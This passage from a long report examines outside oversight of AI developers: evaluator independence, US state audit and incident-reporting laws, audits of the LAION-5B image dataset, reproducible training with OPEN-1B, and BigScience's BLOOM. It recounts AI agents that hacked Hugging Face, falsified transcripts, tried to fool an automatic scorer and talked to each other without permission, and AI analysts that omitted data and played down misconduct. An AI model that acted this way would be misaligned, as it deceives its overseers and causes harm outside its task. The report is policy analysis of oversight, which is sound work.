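Gyges mainly questions the evaluators' independence. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks. Gyges calls the comparison false because those supervisors work for the government and the banks cannot send them away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify evaluators with such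 ties. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, which Gyges points out are worth a great deal of money. Some of METR's funding also came from a programme that, according to Gyges, was funded by an organisation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic.

The evidence does not support Gyges's further view that the arrangement is an attempt to evade oversight. METR told the public that Anthropic had withheld most of the best evidence, and criticised the wording of its risk report. In August it published findings that contradicted OpenAI's account of a motive. An evaluator that existed only to reassure the public would not have done these things. Still, METR has twice acknowledged that its need for good relationships affected its judgement calls, and no outsider can tell by how much. The companies' ability to end an evaluator's access probably matters more than the free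 tokens, because METR could buy computing power elsewhere but could not purchase access to Anthropic.

Depth of access, independence and variety are separate qualities, and improving one can leave the others unchanged or make them worse. The six METR staff at Anthropic have the deepest access of any evaluators described here, but they depend on the company's goodwill and come from a single organisation. The volunteers who found OpenAI's agents on public websites had no obligations to OpenAI and could publish whatever they liked, but they saw none of its internal records. OpenAI's scheme admits four organisations instead of one, but gives most of them narrower access than METR has at Anthropic.

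The four are also fairly similar. All of them specialise in studying AI models, and some have close connections with OpenAI. Apollo has done joint research with OpenAI on the company's methods for preventing deception, some of which it might now have to criticise. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned down the offer. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part of the scheme looks much like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a contractor that reports mainly to the client is not doing an external audit in the usual sense.

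Anthropic has looked somewhat further afield for evaluators, and is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture brings experience from another field, but Anthropic pays it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. These other evaluators add the most variety, but Anthropic gives them less access than METR has and narrower rights to publish.

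Anthropic is also in early discussions with Hugging Face, which would bring a different interest because it hosts open models and was the victim of July's attack. Solaiman, its head of policy, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would let evaluators check one another's work, which is hardly possible when only one team is allowed to see the evidence.

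Publishing the evidence is another way to get more varied scrutiny. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outsiders have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence, other scientists can tell a good investigation from one that favours the company. Cotra also expects scientists outside the industry to bring fresh perspectives and different incentives, because they would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than company staff from faster progress.

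Cotra thinks the report on the Hugging Face attack came fairly close to this standard. METR's November assessment of Anthropic fell further short, despite the deeper access, because Anthropic removed so much of the evidence. Some of that secrecy is reasonable if the information would help competitors move faster, and METR could not have seen the evidence without accepting the condition. As a result, a few people at one organisation know much more about a fully closed company than before, but other scientists can do little to check their reasoning. METR tentatively plans to repeat its four-company exercise in late 2026, and each company can decline to take part.

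## The Illinois audit law and proposals for compulsory access

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, five days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. From 2028, the law will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York already had laws on the safety practices of large developers, but *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that only Illinois requires these annual audits.

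### What the auditor checks and sees

The Illinois General Assembly's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The audit requirement applies to developers of these models if they and their affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Neither condition depends on whether a model is released, so fully closed models are included.

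From 2028 these developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how they manage catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to contribute by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The framework must also cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers.

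Each year the auditor checks whether the developer has followed its framework and met several related duties, including publishing a report with each new release and making no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, describe any material departures from the rules and recommend improvements. The duty to report incidents is in another part of the act, so the audit does not directly cover it.

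The developer chooses and may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety. Illinois does not license these auditors, and an accounting firm could presumably qualify by hiring specialists.

The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the act. METR had no such right at OpenAI in August and could only request materials. But the act does not mention querying a model, examining its weights or interviewing staff. An auditor who wants to do any of these must argue that a compliance check requires it, and the act provides no procedure for settling a disagreement. The developer may also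 insist that the auditor read documents on its premises and take no copies.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety, but it must describe and justify the removals as far as those concerns allow. Even state officials have a right only to the redacted version. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For any company large enough to need an audit, the first penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

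### The July incident under four sets of rules

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires an audit. Each makes large developers describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but sets no minimum for that use. SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force when the agents attacked Hugging Face. The RAISE Act reached its final form in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

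The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting the legal duties in the EU's AI Act. Signatories, including OpenAI, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they search early and find no suitable evaluator.

The table applies all four to the research model that ran most of the agents in the attack, as if each had been fully in effect.

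| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 | Voluntary; the European Commission gained power to enforce the underlying duties in August 2026 |
| Is the research model covered? | Yes, if it passed 10²⁶ operations | Yes, on the same condition, if OpenAI developed or ran it partly in New York | Yes, on the same condition | Probably not, because OpenAI never intended to release it |
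| Do outsiders get access? | No | No | An auditor sees records, but not necessarily the model | Not to this model |
| Must OpenAI report the attack? | The state said no, but the wording is arguable | Arguable, with the same definition | Arguable, with the same definition | Arguably, because a public model took part |
| Deadline for a reportable incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach |

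OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing power went into the research model. But the model probably passed the threshold, because OpenAI described it as "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the broadcaster KQED.

Location can matter more for a closed model than for a public one. The RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York (New York State Senate, 2026). A popular chatbot easily meets that test, but a model that a few people use in a San Francisco office may not. Illinois puts a similar limit on its registration duty, but not expressly on the audit.

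Goyal and colleagues write that the attack did not trigger SB 53's reporting duty, and California's government took the same view. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. But the wording of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) makes this less certain.

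SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident", and the other two states copied the definition. Two kinds require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The attack fits none of these. The fourth kind requires no injury, but a model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

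Goyal and colleagues summarise the law as covering behaviour "outside of an evaluation", which implies a broader exemption than the law contains. The attack began in a test, but it could still count under the law because OpenAI designed that test to measure hacking, not to see whether agents would deceive OpenAI.

In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the same conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found the answer "far from clear", partly because nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. Snow gave the state's view on August 10, before the investigators' report of August 26 supplied much of the missing evidence, including falsified transcripts and a long effort to fool an automatic scorer.

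The remaining condition is catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to meet because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. But the statute lists an unsupervised cyberattack as a route to catastrophe, and OpenAI's agents had just carried one out. Goyal and colleagues are right about how California treated the attack, but a court could reasonably decide either way under the statute's text.

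The EU code calls for signatories to report a serious cyberattack involving their models, even if nobody dies. The AI Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so it probably doesn't cover the research model. But the rest of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. It is unsettled whether a copy running in an internal test without its usual safeguards still counts as the marketed model.

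A report to California would have told the public very little. The report has to give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. The state keeps reports confidential and publishes only anonymised annual totals. OpenAI's announcement on July 21 gave more detail. A broader reporting duty would have mattered more for the agents' earlier activity on the German wiki and RubyGems, which the public learned about from volunteers.

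All three state laws give governments some regular information about fully closed models. Normally every three months, large developers must send a confidential summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a duty can reward a company for assessing less, since a company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. They also criticise limits on sharing what states learn. New York's law expressly lets officials pass these summaries to other government bodies, while the corresponding provisions in California and Illinois mention only other kinds of report.

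### Proposals to widen the duties

The attack prompted calls for stronger regulation. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom was wrong to veto Wiener's earlier, broader bill. OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

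Arnold and Llerena propose requiring companies to report surprising behaviour, dangerous new capabilities and security failures before anyone is hurt. They argue that officials often need the information in such a report to tell whether a model was deceptive or whether risk has increased. A company could send a brief notice first and a full account once it had contained the problem. Officials would also have the power to investigate, so they would not depend on what the company volunteered.

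A bill that reached the New York State Senate (2026) in May would add annual outside verification to the RAISE Act. It improves on the Illinois law in several ways. State officials would set the level of access and accredit the verifiers, and they could read unredacted reports. Verifiers would publish their own summaries and check whether the company's redactions were lawful and whether its public statements matched their findings. From 2029, developers could hire only accredited verifiers, though they would still choose which one.

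Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole organisation. At the fourth level, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which they equate with the best practice of early 2026, for frontier AI in general. They want the leading companies to reach the second level soon, and say that nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth.

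The August investigation illustrates why the upper levels are so difficult. The investigators checked OpenAI's transcripts against a message board, but OpenAI had supplied the message board too. To rule out deception, an auditor would need a record of the company's computer activity that the company could not edit.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change, and serious incidents to trigger a new review. The Illinois law requires only one audit a year. OpenAI's agents went from their first message boards to the attack in about two months, so an annual audit might have come long after the attack.

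Charnock and colleagues address a narrower problem, the access that evaluators need to test one model for dangerous capabilities. Their three access levels are black-box access with minimal information about the model, grey-box access with substantial information, and white-box access with comprehensive information. They treat time as a separate part of access, since even the weights are of limited use to an evaluator who has them for only three days. The EU code requires suitable access without defining it in detail, and these levels would give companies and regulators common terms for describing it.

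With a fixed scale, a regulator who grants "level two" to every auditor may not give some of them what they need. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, the fairness auditor benefited more from extra queries than from access to hidden layers, while the lie detector benefited more from the hidden layers. It would be better to start with the question the auditor has to answer, then decide on access, data and computing power together.

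Other proposals concern researchers who test models without a company's invitation. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues observe that companies' terms of service can forbid tests that reveal dangerous behaviour. They ask developers to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they act in good faith and follow disclosure rules. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and a larger group also propose a standard form for reporting flaws, a disclosure programme at each company and a shared centre that would pass reports to every affected developer, because a trick that defeats one model often works on others.

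These protections would help people who test API models, but a fully closed model has no outside accounts to suspend. They could still help volunteers like those who traced OpenAI's agents across public websites and had no obvious place to send their evidence. The state laws offer such volunteers limited help. Each provides a channel for any member of the public to report a critical safety incident, but officials need not review the reports, and the narrow definition of an incident still applies. Brundage and colleagues also support legal protection, but only for researchers who follow established good practice, so that it does not excuse carelessness.

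### Objections and replies

Companies object that auditors would learn their trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, prospective buyers and security testers under strict terms. An AI company could let one or two members of an audit team read the most sensitive files on its premises. This argument is persuasive for documents, but auditors cannot forget what they have learned about how a company trains its models, so cooling-off periods before they change jobs are important. Redaction also has drawbacks, as METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic showed.

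Audits that involve the weights are harder to secure, because each additional person or computer with access gives a thief another way to steal them. The Illinois compliance audit can mostly avoid this problem by relying on records. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could read material too sensitive to hand over and summarize it for the auditor. The August investigators used AI analysts in much this way and found that the analysts omitted data and played down misconduct. Such errors will be very hard to catch if the auditor cannot see the original records.

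The audit fee is unlikely to be a serious burden for a company with $500 million in revenue. Arnold and Llerena suggest limiting the burden by requiring periodic reports instead of a rushed assessment before every release. The shortage of qualified auditors is a bigger constraint than money. Even METR's narrow study at Anthropic took a lot of labour, and Illinois will require a broader, though perhaps shallower, review at every large developer. If the state accepts inexperienced firms to fill the gap, the remaining objection will become more serious.

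One objection is that audits turn into box-ticking. In Illinois, the auditor measures a company mainly against a framework the company wrote itself, and the company faces a penalty for breaking it. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise making few specific promises. An auditor could fault OpenAI for continuing its hacking test after the June 27 alert if the company's framework required staff to stop any test in which agents communicate without permission. The same decision might pass if the framework promised only an "appropriate response".

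One reply is to have the state set minimum standards for developers' frameworks, as a second bill in the New York State Senate would do. Brundage and colleagues would also let auditors choose their own criteria, and would create a body to supervise them, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of American public companies. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out AI assessments, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they have an interest in the growth of auditing, but the proposal would also subject those organisations to more supervision than they face now.

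### Whether compulsory audits have worked elsewhere

The Illinois audits have not begun, so their effect cannot yet be measured. An earlier AI audit law in New York City has required annual bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but it lets employers judge whether their tools are covered. Wright and colleagues examined 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found published audits from only 18. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law and how many had decided it did not apply to them. They also did not test whether the audits made hiring fairer.

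Better evidence comes from workplace safety. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared Californian workplaces randomly chosen for inspection with similar workplaces that were not chosen, and found that inspection reduced injuries by 9.4%. The inspectors worked for the state and could impose fines, so the result supports government inspection more directly than private auditing.

The closest comparison is a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that auditors chosen and paid by the factories they audited often reported illegal emissions as legal. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut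 their pollution. Rechecking an AI auditor's work would be harder, because pollution is much easier to measure than the risk from an AI model. But Illinois lets each developer choose and pay its own auditor, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

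## What outsiders found in the open image dataset LAION-5B

Anyone could download LAION-5B, an index of about 5.85 billion images on the public web, so the people who audited it needed no permission. An auditor in Illinois, by contrast, will see the records that a developer hands over. LAION, a German nonprofit, compiled the index in 2022 for training AI models that connect images with text, such as image generators. Each entry has a link, a caption and some extra information, including an automatic estimate of how likely the image is to be pornographic or otherwise unsafe. Developers follow the links and download the images themselves. Access to training data is a form of outside-the-box access, which the leading companies rarely give.

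### The first audits

LAION wanted to give researchers an open counterpart to the private dataset OpenAI used to train CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. It took image links and captions from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and used CLIP to discard pairs in which the caption did not fit the image. The first version, LAION-400M, appeared in 2021 with about 414 million pairs and a page for searching them.

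Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) report in *Multimodal datasets* that typing ordinary words such as "Asian", "aunty" and "abuela" (Spanish for grandmother) into that search page returned images from pornographic websites, including depictions of rape. To check whether the search engine was at fault, they also downloaded the captions and links and searched them directly. Of 34,516 entries whose captions contained "desi", a word for people or things from South Asia, 11,782 (34%) also had at least one of seven mostly sexual terms in the caption or link. LAION's automatic label marked only 164 of these as unsafe, and LAION had estimated that less than 1% of the whole dataset was unsafe.

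The 34% figure is rough. The list of terms included "hot" and "adult", so a simple text search could have counted a link containing "photo" or an advertisement for an adult's costume. Birhane and colleagues call for more sophisticated filtering. But the images they saw clearly showed that the dataset contained a lot of pornography and that LAION's labels missed some of it.

In *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), Birhane and colleagues used a program to score the hatefulness of 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12 million from the English part of the larger LAION-5B. According to *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), hateful text was more common in the larger set, which counts against the hope that more data dilutes bad material.

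### How Stanford searched for illegal images

People who worked with the dataset had long suspected that it also linked to child sexual abuse images. LAION's lead engineer wrote in a public chat in 2021 that the team had tried to remove such links but could give no guarantee. In August 2022, someone reported a suspicious caption to Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset, and one of LAION-5B's engineers dealt with it seven months later. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) also quotes Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, as saying that people had spent a lot of time looking for such images and found none.

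One reason for the uncertainty is that US law makes it a crime to view or possess child sexual abuse material (CSAM), even for research, so not just anyone can audit an open dataset for it. David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, began auditing LAION-5B for CSAM in September 2023 after a tip from Alex Champandard, an AI researcher. He reported the results in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023).

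Thiel's team worked with fingerprints of images and never looked at the images themselves. In Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, an interview, Thiel explains the main steps:

1. The team selected entries that LAION's own software had rated as probably unsafe.
2. It sent their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches an image and compares its fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The fingerprint stays recognisable if someone resizes or slightly alters the image.
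3. It passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity whose staff may lawfully view such material and could rule out false matches.
4. It looked for other entries that resembled the confirmed ones and checked those in the same way.

The team also checked the dataset against a list of exact fingerprints from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and used a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, to look for abuse images that no database yet contained. It reported the links it found so that the websites could take the images down.

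### What the counts mean

The team examined more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). That is about half a percent of the dataset, though the team had picked the part most likely to contain abuse images. It found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside bodies confirmed 1,008 of them.

Thiel's report calls the result a significant undercount. About 30% of the links the team checked were already dead, so a developer who downloaded the images earlier might have trained on some that nobody can now examine. Asked for a guess, Thiel told Hendrix the true number could be two to five times what the team found.

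LAION disagrees. It later compared the whole dataset with 16.2 million fingerprints from the Canadian charity and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and with others from Thiel. LAION (2024) reports 2,236 matches, including all 1,008 confirmed cases, and describes this as a strict upper bound because many of the matching links are probably dead. But it is an upper bound only on what LAION could match. The comparison relied on exact fingerprints, which change completely if someone alters an image even slightly, and it could not find abuse images that the two organisations had never seen. Only 1,714 of the 3,114 fingerprints Thiel supplied had a match, which may mean the method misses some cases. Both sides' figures are still in the thousands, among billions of entries.

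### Who found which fault

These audits are better evidence for the value of varied contributors than the hunt for OpenAI's agents is, because different people found different kinds of fault. Birhane and colleagues thought to search for words such as "desi" and "abuela". Thiel had worked on child safety at Facebook and Instagram. The Register reports that an artist found medical photographs from her surgery in LAION-5B, and hardly anyone else could have known that she had never agreed to their publication. Human Rights Watch later gave LAION 399 links that it thought exposed private information about children. LAION confirmed only some of these but removed every link that matched.

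LAION was an open project, but its team lacked expertise in child safety. The team filtered out some illegal material using software and keywords it had chosen itself. Thiel says LAION could have removed every known abuse image while assembling the dataset if it had consulted a child-safety organisation. Because the project was open, outsiders could supply the missing expertise, but by then people had been downloading the dataset for at least sixteen months.

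### Repairing the dataset

LAION withdrew its datasets on December 19, 2023, the day it learned of the findings and a day before Stanford published them. It complains that it heard about them from Bloomberg, although Stanford had known for weeks or months, and that it could have acted sooner with earlier notice. The complaint is fair, and Thiel acknowledged to 404 Media that there had been no contact with LAION.

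If LAION had removed only the few thousand links to abuse images, anyone with the old version could have compared it with the new one to get a list of them. Thiel came to think that LAION should scrap or drastically change the dataset. In August 2024, LAION released a revised version, Re-LAION-5B, without the 2,236 links. It had also removed about 65 million other entries that looked suspicious, so people with an old copy can use the new version to clean it without learning which entries were illegal.

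This is a clear case of outsiders finding a fault and helping the developer fix it. But the fix depends on people installing it. After the new version appeared, a Hugging Face employee posting as yjernite in *Legal issue(s)* had to ask a user to update or remove what seemed to be a copy of the original.

### The models that nobody could recall

Developers had already trained models on the old dataset. The best known is Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight image generator that the company Runway released in 2022. Thiel recommended in his report that platforms stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked added safeguards. But Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face until Runway removed it on August 29, 2024, after researchers had asked why it was still there. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes Runway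 as calling the removal a "planned deprecation" of old models.

By then the removal could achieve little. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports more than six million downloads from Hugging Face in the preceding month and hundreds of derived models on another site. Other users have since put copies back on Hugging Face. Better-filtered successors did not solve the problem either, because many users disliked the filtering in Stable Diffusion 2.0 and deliberately stayed with the older model. Seger and colleagues had warned that users of open weights might never install a correction.

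It is uncertain how much of the harm came from the illegal images. Stanford's report says that they probably influenced the model, and that repeated copies could make it reproduce the likenesses of particular victims. But a model can also generate abuse images by combining what it learned from legal pornography and from ordinary pictures of children. Removing the illegal links before training would have spared victims the use of their images, but probably would not have stopped the model from generating such material. Thiel thinks developers should also have kept either sexual images or images of children out of the training data.

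Thiel knew of at least five recent cases in which people had made sexual images of schoolchildren, probably with models derived from Stable Diffusion. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) has since found more AI-made abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025, though nobody can say what share came from models trained on LAION-5B.

Google avoided the problem of recalling a released model by keeping the first version of Imagen closed. It had trained the model partly on LAION-400M, and its concerns about that data were part of the reason it decided against release. Keeping the model closed probably prevented some misuse, and the decision was easier because the faults in LAION-400M were public knowledge.

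### Training data that outsiders cannot check

Thiel suspects that other image generators have the same problem to varying degrees, and points out that the study was possible only because LAION had been open about its data. This gives developers a bad incentive to keep their datasets private, since LAION's openness led to a scandal, while a company with an equally contaminated private dataset would have faced no questions. Thiel adds that newer versions of Stable Diffusion are safer in some ways, but their makers disclose less about the training data.

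Closed developers do say they take precautions. In April 2024, ten companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, committed to child-safety principles drawn up by Thorn and another nonprofit, which call for finding and removing abuse images before training. The companies are supposed to report on their progress. Thorn's head of data science, Rebecca Portnoff, hopes that outside audits will eventually let the scheme "move past the honor system". In November, OpenAI (2026) described a classifier that detects abuse images, including its data, tests and known limitations. Outsiders can learn about the classifier from this description, but not what OpenAI's own training sets contain.

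Nobody outside these companies can verify such reports. When The Register asked Stability AI, which funded Stable Diffusion, whether its models had learned from abuse images, the company replied that it had used "a filtered subset" of LAION-5B. Outsiders cannot check that answer without a list of the entries in the subset. Testing the finished model is only a partial substitute. WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* describes a way to test whether a model could produce illegal images without having it produce any, but what a model can produce may differ from what was in its training data.

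LAION's repair of the dataset suggests a way to audit closed data without publishing it. LAION removed known abuse images by comparing lists of fingerprints, without opening any links. An outside auditor could run the same comparison on a company's private training data and publish only the number of matches. This would find little besides known images. To find stereotypes, for example, Birhane and colleagues had to read captions and look at pictures. The auditor would also have to be sure that the company had handed over the data it used.

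### A training run that others can repeat

OPEN-1B, a small language model from September 2026, is an attempt to settle that last doubt. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues at the company Gensyn point out in *OPEN-1B* (2026) that even fully open models usually require trust, because a person who follows the published recipe ends up with slightly different weights and cannot tell whether the difference is an accident of computing or comes from undisclosed data.

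The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts from the left, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00, then adds the second 0.004 and gets 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 1.008, which it rounds up to 1.01. Chips used for training split each long sum among thousands of parallel units, and different chips combine the parts in different orders. Training repeats such sums an enormous number of times, and each result feeds into the next.

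Gensyn's software makes every machine add numbers in the same order and round them the same way. It also fixes the random numbers and the order of the training text, however many machines take part. Gensyn published the data, the code, a copy of the model after every hundred training steps, and a fingerprint of the model's state at each step. An auditor can start from one of these copies, replay a step on a single ordinary computer, and compare fingerprints, which won't match if even one number differs.

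Gensyn needed 48 high-end processors for about four weeks to run the 80,957 steps. A single processor would take more than two years, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check different steps. Together, the volunteers would need to check nearly all of them. If a developer had slipped undisclosed data into one step, volunteers who checked 1,000 steps at random would have a 1.2% chance of catching it. If 100 steps were corrupted, the chance of catching at least one would be about 71%. The paper explains the procedure but gives no results from outside auditors.

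A complete audit would prove that a model's weights came only from the declared data and code. This would rule out a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) planted with secret data, but it would not show that the published data are harmless. An image generator trained on LAION-5B, with its data and code declared, would have passed even though the dataset contained abuse images. Somebody still has to examine the data, and OPEN-1B's collection has 332 million documents. Donaghy and colleagues write that an auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present", which is too strong, because knowing what data a model was trained on does not reveal what it learned.

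The audit also covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then train their models to follow instructions and act as agents, and OPEN-1B offers no evidence that this later stage can be made repeatable. The library that fixes the order of the sums is proprietary, so auditors have to trust Gensyn's software unless someone writes an independent version.

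Slow training is the main obstacle to using the method on larger models. Training was about five times slower than with ordinary software, and nearly seven times slower including the time spent computing fingerprints, most of which Gensyn expects to eliminate. Partly for this reason, the team trained OPEN-1B on a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a fully open model of similar size. OPEN-1B averages 50.1 on ten standard tests, compared with 61.5 for OLMo 2 1B.

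By a common rule of thumb, training OPEN-1B took about 4 × 10²¹ operations, and a model at the threshold of the Illinois law takes about 25,000 times as many. No company is likely to accept a fivefold increase in the cost of a run that size. A developer could more cheaply make only part of a run repeatable, but an auditor could then vouch only for that part. Secrecy is less of an obstacle than cost, because an evaluator inside the company could replay steps on private data and tell the public whether the fingerprints matched.

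## BLOOM, a language model built in the open

BigScience, a research workshop that ran from 2021 to 2022, tried to involve a wide range of people before it trained anything, whereas LAION found out what its team had overlooked only after publishing its dataset. *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), an account by several participants, describes the approach they wanted to avoid as "train first, ask questions later". The workshop's language model, BLOOM, has 176 billion weights, about as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, and covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

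The project grew out of talks between Hugging Face and the operators of Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. France granted the computing time, and volunteers did much of the remaining work. They started with ten working groups and ended with 30, on subjects including model design, privacy, law and data handling. The organisers approached national libraries, universities and grassroots groups while the project's goals were still undecided, and tried to recruit group leaders as varied as the members.

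### Who took part

Counts of the participants differ. *Stronger Together* (2023) reproduces part of the workshop's ethical charter, which mentions 50 countries. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) gives more than 1,000 participants from 60 countries. Akiki and colleagues report over 1,200 registrations but could identify only 365 people who contributed directly to the published work. The 308 contributors on their map lived in 38 countries, with the largest group in the United States. The 365 would leave out anyone who only joined discussions, but that number is still a better guide than registrations to who shaped the model.

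A smaller group did most of the work. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) lists 35 "major contributors", who spent more than a fifth of their time on BigScience or without whom the model would not have been built.

Akiki and colleagues also surveyed the participants, but only 24 replied. Most had a background in computer science and worked mainly with other computer scientists, and most were unpaid. They rated the project highly, though some disliked the dominance of English and the poor communication between groups. With so few replies, the survey may mostly reflect people who had enjoyed taking part.

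The volunteers depended on Hugging Face. Two of its employees managed the programme, and the company often provided staff or money when making decisions by consensus threatened a deadline. Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have achieved as much without this help. They also acknowledge that a much smaller group could have trained a multilingual model, but they wanted a larger one so that the model would be responsible and inclusive.

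### How volunteers chose the languages and data

The organisers started with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages. On the advice of language communities, they expanded Swahili to the whole Niger-Congo family, which covers much of sub-Saharan Africa, and Hindi and Urdu to a wider group of South Asian languages. Then any three participants fluent in another language could add it if they promised to select sources and guide how the project processed them. The final list includes Basque and Catalan but not German, Japanese or Russian, evidently because committed volunteers mattered more than the number of speakers.

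To find text, BigScience held online hackathons (short collaborative work sessions) with groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages. *Documenting Geographically and Contextually Diverse Data Sources* (McMillan-Major, Alyafeai and colleagues, 2022) reports that only 41 people submitted sources, fewer than hoped. English and Spanish made up about half of the target languages recorded in the resulting catalogue, and Basque had 23 entries while Chinese had 20. McMillan-Major and colleagues attribute the imbalance partly to where the participants came from and which languages they knew, so inviting more people changed the data in favour of the participants' own languages.

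The training set, called ROOTS, holds 1.6 terabytes of text and code. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) reports that 62% came from sources that participants had selected and documented. The other 38% came from a general crawl of the web, because the chosen sources did not supply enough text for a model of BLOOM's size. English provides 30% of the total. Twenty-two of the 46 human languages are from sub-Saharan Africa, but together they provide about 0.4 gigabytes, less than 0.03%. One of them, Chitumbuka, which is spoken in Malawi and Zambia, has less text than a short novel.

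Fluent speakers also helped clean the data by setting separate filters for each language. They aimed to remove spam and broken text but keep anything "written by humans for humans", whatever its content. Le Scao and colleagues illustrate the danger of cruder filters with an earlier dataset. Its makers used a list of banned words to remove pornography, but this also removed text about LGBTQ+ people and text in African American English. A computer scientist working alone might not notice such a loss in a language they couldn't read.

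Having many contributors did not prevent ordinary mistakes. A bug caused the software that prepared BLOOM's programming data to keep only code under one family of licences. Laurençon and colleagues disclose the error, so anyone studying how BLOOM writes code can allow for it.

### Who controlled the data and the model

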